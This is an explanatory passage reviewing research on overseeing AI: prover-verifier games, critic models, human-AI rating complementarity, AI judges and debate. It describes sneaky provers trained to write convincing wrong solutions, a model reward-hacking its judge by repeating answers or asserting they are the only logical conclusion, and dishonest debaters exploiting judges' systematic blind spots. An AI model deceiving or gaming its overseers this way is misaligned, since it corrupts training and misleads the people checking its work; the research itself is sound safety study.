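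The effect of a mistake also depends on how the claims fit together. In a proof, one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, so the 36% figure applies. If a conclusion needs only three of five independent arguments to be sound, it can still hold when a rater has misjudged one of them.

When a summary is built up in layers, the raters at the upper levels see only other summaries, so they can't catch a mistake made lower down. But someone who has all the layers can trace a statement in the final summary back to the original passage. Wu and colleagues count this among the advantages of splitting the task. A project could trace a random sample of statements to find the level at which most errors enter.

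### Tasks that do not split

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, which the chapter makes clear is an invitation to dance. The model saw only part of the chapter and summarised the request as a proposal of marriage. Earlier summaries can supply some of the missing background, but they help less with a mystery, where a detail in the third chapter may matter only because of the ending. Wu and colleagues also describe a book in which resentment between two characters builds through many small moments, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

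Practical work sometimes can't be divided among raters for the same reason. A contract clause may look harmless to a rater who hasn't read a definition 300 pages earlier that changes its meaning. The median program from the earlier examples is easier to divide. One rater can check whether it sorts the list, another whether it picks the middle value, and a third what it does when the list has two middle values.

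To find out whether a task can be split into parts that are judged separately, a team can have experts judge a few dozen complete outputs and compare their verdicts with those obtained by combining ratings of the parts. If the parts pass and the experts agree that each one is fine but still reject the whole, rating the parts more carefully won't help, because the fault lies in how they fit together. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question how many real tasks people can split.

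### Training the model to be checkable

Some answers are hard to check because of how the model writes them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training can cause this. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before training, especially on problems it often got wrong.

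To keep solutions readable, the researchers adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions meant to convince the verifier. Depending on its instructions, it acts as the helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, or the sneaky prover, which should write wrong ones. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the computing power behind the prover.

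In each round of training, the researchers first train a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. Then they train a fresh prover in both roles against that verifier. The next verifier learns from the tricks this prover found.

The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether the solution is correct, and on the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

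| Solution | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | + the difference | − the difference |
| Wrong, score above average | − the difference | + the difference |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

This rule can penalize a correct solution more than a wrong one. In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution loses 1 point, while a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average loses only 0.3. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but training with it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

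The game is meant to produce two properties. Here h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to problem x, s(x) is a sneaky prover's solution, and v is the verifier's verdict, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

- **Completeness:** for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every sneaky prover of the same kind, if s(x) is wrong then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that these properties hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier moves first and the provers give their best response. The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions. Language models do not satisfy this assumption, and their training may not reach an equilibrium, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

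Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them. That last result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, so it is uncertain evidence about false approvals, the errors that matter most to a project that trains on ratings. Other projects could still use the sneaky prover's solutions as realistic flawed work for testing raters.

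The contractors could do school mathematics but were short of time, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried raters than about raters who lack the knowledge. The method also needs problems with known answers during training, and the researchers tried it on only one set of problems. Training became unstable and the prover performed poorly when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were equal in size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read.

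### What readability costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, but they think they may have overestimated it. Their prover used the same text to work out an answer and to justify it, so pressure to write clearly may have hurt its reasoning. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

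In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), researchers tested this idea by keeping the solver fixed and using a new version of the game to train a separate translator, which puts the solver's solutions into a form that a verifier can check. They report more readable solutions with no loss of accuracy, though the readability gain is a qualitative judgement and they leave studies with human readers to future work. They suggest that the original tax may also have arisen because the 2024 prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

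A separate translator also does not change the solver's reasoning, which avoids the risk of teaching the solver to hide its intentions. But the rater then reads a justification written afterwards, which may not describe how the solver reached its answer. Such a justification is enough for a mathematics problem, where a valid proof settles the question, but a rater checking an investment recommendation would also want to know whether the model had a reason it left out.

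Rewarding correct final answers has since become a common way to train models that reason at length, so newer models may be harder to follow. The mathematician who found one of OpenAI's 2026 papers unintelligible is an example, but one case doesn't establish a trend. A developer could check for one by repeating the 45-second test on successive models, using problems of the same difficulty, and counting how often people approve wrong solutions.

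### Testing whether anyone understood

A person can approve readable work without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose a test of understanding for companies that use AI to write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind their next models. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it without telling the team, and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible would have up to about 90 minutes to explain the work. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

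The team would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. At least one person should be able to answer each important question, and the auditors would look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it. If the team failed, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company could suspend the whole unit's right to release anything. Teams could appeal, and a failure would not count against anyone in a performance review.

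Auditors could examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, 20 random audits would find no failures 36% of the time (0.95^20). The proposal therefore lets auditors choose some of the work they examine using warning signs, such as little human review.

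No company has tried these audits. The two worked examples in the proposal are fictional, and an AI model drafted them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with no binding penalties. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they would not know whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find the gaps.

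Their own data come from 224 organisations that publish AI code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with signs of AI use. For other changes it fell to 46%, even though people kept reviewing about 80% of them. This is indirect evidence, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

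A project that trains on human feedback could give its raters a smaller version of the test. After a rater approves the median program, the project could hide any AI-written explanation and ask what the program returns for the list 9, 1, 5. A rater who understands the faulty program will answer 1 and realise that approving it was a mistake, while one who answers 5, the correct median, has assumed that the program works. If many raters answer 5, the explanations are leading people to approve code they don't understand.

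## Giving raters an AI assistant, and dividing the rating between people and models

A rater who approves the faulty median program might reject it if somebody suggested trying the list 9, 1, 5. Running that test takes much less skill than thinking of it. A critic model can help a rater whenever checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A project can also have an AI system rate some of the outputs and have people rate the rest. Both arrangements depend on people catching errors that the AI system misses.

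### How developers train a critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic for summaries at OpenAI. People wrote questions and answers about short passages. The researchers trained a model on these examples and had people criticize its answers. They then trained a new model to answer questions and criticize answers, and had people judge whether its criticisms were valid and helpful. The model learned from these judgements to rank its own criticisms. One question was about the setting of a story about an unusually hard-working king. The answer described a medieval kingdom, and was criticized for not mentioning that the setting was a video game.

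Developers can also train a critic with RLHF, by having raters compare its criticisms, but then the original difficulty returns. A rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell which of two criticisms is better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by planting the errors. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written:

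1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They score whether each one caught the bug, whether it left out serious problems, and whether it reported problems that don't exist or don't matter.
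4. The researchers train the critic on the overall scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when nobody had told them where the bug was.

### Real flaws and invented ones

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic by asking people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries, alone or with eight suggestions from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had deliberately hidden. People found 45% of the hidden flaws with the suggestions and 27% without. With the suggestions, they criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without them, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of all criticisms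 valid with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

The task was fairly easy, however, and took at most about ten minutes. The model had also learned from criticisms written by the same pool of people, so it was unlikely to produce a criticism that none of them would have written. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can make raters more thorough, but weaker evidence that it can show them flaws beyond their understanding.

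CriticGPT faced a harder task because it was compared with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. It still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a review. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

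Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT. They started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own.

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Between the other two |

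The team was therefore more thorough than the contractor and more accurate than the critic, but it didn't find more bugs than the critic alone.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from people accepting unjustified criticisms, because there was no answer key to check them against.

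A critic that writes longer reviews catches more bugs and also invents more. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques of a program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. They did not know which setting would be best for training.

A made-up example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are wrong and raters always follow the critic. A cautious critic flags 300 of the wrong programs and 60 of the right ones, so 84% of verdicts are correct. A talkative critic flags 380 of the wrong ones and 240 of the right ones, so only 74% are correct. But 16% of the programs approved with the cautious critic are wrong, compared with 5% for the talkative one, so training that reinforces approved programs would reinforce fewer bad ones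 with the talkative critic. However, raters using the talkative critic also reject 40% of the good programs. If those programs have something in common, such as an unfamiliar method, training will discourage it.

To settle the question, developers would have to collect separate ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. For the same reason, they never trained a model on critic-assisted ratings. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs would produce a better model, but noted that this assumption could fail if the critic introduces consistent errors of its own.

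### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

A critic can help only with flaws that it describes. Suppose a model assigns the median program a 90% probability of containing a flaw, but its written criticism mentions only a variable name. The rater sees a trivial complaint and approves the program.

Saunders and colleagues looked for this problem by training one model to write answers, estimate whether an answer has a flaw, and write criticisms. Since the same model did all three, whatever it had learned about good answers should also have been available when it wrote criticisms. The model produced two answers to each question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between them. One was to pick the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model criticise both answers and pick the one whose valid criticisms people judged less serious.

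On summaries, the model's own estimate led to better choices than its criticisms did, and the gap did not close as the models grew. The estimate also worked better on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, but criticisms worked better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as criticism.

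Hidden knowledge about flaws might not explain the whole gap on summaries. A model may learn that answers in a certain writing style tend to be worse without knowing what is wrong with any of them. On the other hand, people threw out the invalid criticisms, and without that filter the model's criticisms would have been an even worse guide.

Developers can use the gap to find outputs that need closer attention. If the model estimates that an answer is probably flawed but its criticisms don't persuade the rater, developers can send the answer to an expert.

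### Showing evidence without the verdict

An assistant can also mislead a rater. Over-reliance means trusting an assistant when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than they would alone. Under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* measured both in a fact-checking task where people judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate.

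The researchers trained an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating. They used the share of runs that agreed with this rating as the fact-checker's confidence.

On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. When people decided those 280 sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This is an example of complementarity, where a good combination of people and models beats either alone because they make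 different mistakes. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

They next tried to help people with the difficult sentences, although the assistant was less accurate than the raters on them. They tested nine forms of help on separate groups, using different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only one form significantly raised average accuracy. It showed search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or ratings.

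The explanation is that raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and ratings did better than unaided raters when it was right (86% correct, compared with 71.3%) but significantly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, slightly but not significantly more than the 61.5% for unaided raters.

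Another round with this evidence raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. People from earlier rounds could take part, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% by a later round. By then, the quotations no longer helped raters, and a display that included the fact-checker's ratings and confidence made them less accurate. A project that tests its assistant on new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have experience.

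### What a perfect choice between judges would gain

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied kinds of rating beyond fact-checking with web search. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, possibly unsafe plans by AI agents, cases of possible bias, and records of models that may have been deceptive. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Shi and colleagues compared these committees with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

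Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Their errors overlapped only partly:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, which is the share of items on which using the human answer would correct an error by the model. The risk is the 15.5% on which the human answer would replace a correct one. In symbols, with H = 1 when the people are right and A = 1 when the AI model is right,

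opportunity = P(H = 1, A = 0)  and  risk = P(H = 0, A = 1)

An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the right judge whenever either is right. Its accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The people's accuracy plus the risk gives the same total, 62.5% + 15.5%. The oracle's gain over the better single judge is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. If two equally accurate judges failed on the same items, the opportunity would be zero, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether combining judges is worthwhile.

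The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be for randomly selected rating tasks. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect judge leaves little for the other to add. For example, they excluded a test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less to gain from combining people and models. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 raters on tasks that included long reading passages, spotting deception and expert-level science questions. On the test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The raters weren't chosen for expertise, and specialists would probably have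 done much better on the science questions.

### How suggestions changed what people corrected

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave the rater its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence level. In the other, Gemini split the item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

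The suggestions from Sonnet barely changed overall accuracy, but they changed which items people got right:

| | No help | Three suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy of an oracle | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the others. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and 20.6% of that is 7.1%. After seeing the suggestions, people agreed with Sonnet more often, so even a perfect selector could have corrected fewer errors. Similarly, with Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

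This matters more for training than the overall accuracy does. If a rater's verdict only repeats the one an AI judge would have given, the project pays for a person's time without getting new information about what the model did wrong. The loss also affected items where a mistake could be dangerous. Raters identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three suggestions and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

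Offering people several answers did not lead them to look beyond the model's top suggestion, even though nobody told them which one it was. When the top suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on items about lying and 16% on items about preferences in conversation. The smaller questions often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

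Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, meaning the comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. They collected each condition in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned raters at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two of the datasets. This difference could explain part of a 26.3-point fall in accuracy on factual questions when people saw the three suggestions.

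They found and fixed two errors that would have distorted the results even more. On one dataset, their software discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them. It discarded almost none of the answers from people who worked through the smaller questions, because that interface constrained what they could enter. On another dataset, the unaided committees had about seven raters per item instead of three because of older data, which made unaided people look better. A project comparing forms of help should give every condition the same number of raters and check how many answers it loses in each.

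Xu and colleagues saw part of the same pattern when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Unlike in the later study, suggestions did not reduce people's accuracy on the model's errors. This may be because the items were so hard that people got few of them right without suggestions.

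They also tried dividing items into smaller questions. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages and 10 on factual questions that needed a search, but it did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which the AI system might have been acting deceptively, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. Before using such a method, a project team should check that the smaller questions still include the one it wants answered.

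The three studies make over-reliance a serious concern, but they are not fully independent, because Rishub Jain helped lead all of them. The evidence from Google DeepMind is the most useful for designing an assistant because it compares many forms of help on the same task.

### Why routing gained so little

Routing means sending each item to whichever judge seems likelier to be right. Its accuracy is

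model's accuracy + (items sent to people that only they get right) − (items sent to people that only the model gets right)

with each bracket as a share of all items. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a router that sent a random half of the items to unaided people would lower accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 63.9%, since it would collect half of the opportunity and half of the larger risk. A router that found 40% of the opportunity while taking on 20% of the risk would reach 67.3%. It would gain two points and still be more than ten short of the oracle.

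Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test items, which favors the method. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than the better single judge, although an oracle could have gained a lot. The better single judge is a demanding baseline, because a project doesn't always know in advance which judge will be better.

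A router needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% on this measure, Gemini's scored 68%, and agreement among the human raters scored only 64%. Methods that read confidence from a smaller model's internal activations did not consistently help.

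Xu and colleagues found that confidence was no better than guessing on the deception items. Their routers left 93% to 99% of decisions to GPT-5-mini and gained 0.4 points. They calculated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The fact-checking system at Google DeepMind did better because its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy, and because people were clearly better than it on the sentences where its confidence was low. A project can check for both conditions on a few hundred items with known answers before it builds a router. It should set the confidence cut-off on one part of the data and measure the gain on another.

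Another weakness of routing by the AI judge's confidence is that people never see the items it rates confidently but wrongly. These are the items people most need to see if the model being trained has learned to exploit the judge's errors. A project could also send people a random sample of high-confidence items and trust the judge's confidence less if they find errors there, though the sample will lower accuracy somewhat when people overrule correct ratings.

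### Asking the person first

A project can also have the person judge alone before seeing the assistant's output. Citing earlier research, *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that requiring people to decide before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues call this approach promising but say it still needs testing on tasks like theirs.

Having raters judge each item before they see the AI's comments lets the project keep both verdicts. Suppose raters judge 1,000 programs, then see a critic's comments and may change their minds. Among the programs with known answers, the project can count how often the comments turned a wrong verdict into a right one and how often they did the reverse. The first verdicts also show how well raters do unaided, so the project can estimate, without a separate study, what routing programs to people or models might achieve. The method takes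 more of each rater's time, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good evidence.

The best form of help depends on how accurate the assistant is compared with the rater on the items being rated. Showing raters the assistant's verdict makes sense only when the project wants them to follow it, and in that case using the verdict directly may be cheaper. When raters should judge for themselves, it is better to show them quotations, test results and other evidence.

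Projects that compare these options should assign raters to them at random and report accuracy separately for items that the assistant gets right and wrong. An overall average can hide a large drop in how often people correct the assistant's mistakes.

### AI raters and written rubrics

If routing adds little and the AI judge is more accurate overall, a developer could let it do all the rating. AI raters are much cheaper than people and can rate far more outputs. Google DeepMind's researchers say current practice is to use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them. People also write the principles that an AI system applies in methods such as Constitutional AI. Developers disclose little about how they divide the work between people and AI.

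A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, often with a weight for each one. If the rubric for the median program only asks "Is the program correct?", the judge has to work out what to check. Judges can more reliably answer specific questions such as "Does it sort the list before choosing a value?" and "What does it return for 9, 1, 5?" But someone has to think of the right questions, and the model can learn to satisfy the rubric while failing in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

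Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained models on the answers that AI judges gave to general questions of this sort. For an answer y to a problem x, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ ln pⱼₖ

where pⱼₖ is the probability that judge j gives to the desired reply to question k, such as "yes" to "Is the answer correct?". The researchers choose the weight wₖ of each question and the weight vⱼ of each judge.

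They tested the method on school mathematics problems without using the known answers in training. A small model judged its own solutions with the question "Is the answer correct?". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as that of a model trained on the true answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to declare that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times, and the judge rated these wrong solutions as correct.

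Rentschler and Roberts then tried a panel of four different AI models, averaging the logarithms of their probabilities so that a single doubtful judge can lower the reward sharply. If three judges give a wrong answer a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model rediscovered patterns of reasoning that most of the panel rated highly even though the answers were wrong. The judges shared the weakness that the model exploited, as human raters do when they all rely on the same few tests.

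Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that adding another AI judge helps less than adding people. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with either model's. An oracle choosing between the two models would have been right on 74.9% of held-out items, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between people and one of the models.

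Showing the judge known answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable through long training, but with only 1% it declined slightly. They suggest that even a few known answers keep the judge's idea of what counts as correct from drifting. The experiments used small models and problems with a single numerical answer, so 1% may not be enough for legal advice or research reports, where even experts can give few answers with certainty. A project that shows the judge some answers still needs to keep others hidden to test the trained model.

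## Debate between two models before a human judge

If a critic working alone invents a flaw, nobody contradicts it. In a debate, two models argue before a human judge who knows less than they do, and each can win by exposing the other's false or misleading statements. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this at OpenAI as a training method. The judge gives a verdict on the debate instead of rating an answer.

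### The game and its tree of arguments

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, a developer can stop at step 2 and use the opening answer. People don't have to judge every debate during training, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

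Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the advantages of each place. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bob had already beaten the answer she chose to defend.

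If a debate has ten turns with two possible statements at each, there are 1,024 possible debates, and the judge reads one of them. That debate is good evidence only if both models argue well. Each then picks the statement that most weakens its opponent's case, so a claim that survives has withstood the best available attack. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a single move in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end and see who is probably the better player.

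Debate can reduce a long calculation to one small check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. So that the judge doesn't have to test every number, Alice must say how many of the primes are below 512 and how many are above, and her two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

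Irving and colleagues describe the general case with ideas from the theory of computation. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can force a win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that she has some statement x that wins whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. A judge who answers alone can settle only problems that are quick to solve, and a judge who checks one model's answer can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because they don't expect real models to play perfectly.

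### Why honesty should win

The argument for debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. The rules let both models give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A model also needs to expose only one misleading point to win, which keeps debates short. Because this rule is unfair to conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point and lose only for overconfidence.

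The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs then argued for different digits, one of them correct, by taking turns to reveal pixels, and accuracy rose to 88.9%. The dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change which digit it argued for, accuracy was only 74.4%. The pixels were always genuine, so the dishonest program could choose misleading evidence but not invent any.

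*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions that this experiment could not answer: whether truth has the advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuading and deceiving.

Critics of Google DeepMind's safety plan, which relies partly on debate, object that debate works only if the debaters already care about the truth, which is what the method is meant to achieve. Defenders reply that the debaters only have to want to win, because the theorems assume capable models and are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. They accept that training may not find that strategy. They also accept that the judge must care about the truth, which is easy to grant if the judge is human. If the judge is an earlier AI model, critics expect it to pass its faults on to its successor, while defenders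 think a more capable judge might also find more of the situations in which the successor would misbehave. The defenders' reply answers the original objection, but it makes the method depend heavily on the judge.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. A debater could open with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, and the refutation might depend on facts that the judge rejects. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, or finding out which questions people cannot judge.

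According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) have since argued that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. In the tree of 1,024 endings, the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose Alice makes five of the ten choices. She has 32 possible sequences of choices, and each can lead to 32 endings, depending on what Bob does. If the judge is wrong about all 32 endings of one sequence and right about the other 992, the judge is right 97% of the time, but Alice can win every debate with a lie by always choosing that sequence. If the 32 errors were scattered at random, Bob could almost always steer away from them.

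Training selects for such sequences because they win debates. Adding judges doesn't help if they share a blind spot, so Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of people or models that differ from one another.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always work out which of Alice's figures is wrong, because Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

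Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no divisor. Bob runs a quick mathematical test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal a divisor. He knows that Alice is wrong about some range, but finding it is far beyond any computer, and Alice doesn't know which range it is either. The judge sees 1,000 simple statements, none of which Bob can refute.

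Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Bob could win by explaining his test if the judge could follow it, but on a legal or scientific question he may have only a trained sense that the conclusion is wrong. The judge can't side with a debater merely for insisting there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true claim.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game, prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the wrong one and instead gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the divisor example, Bob can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor, and Alice can't exploit his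 uncertainty because she doesn't know which range contains the divisor either.

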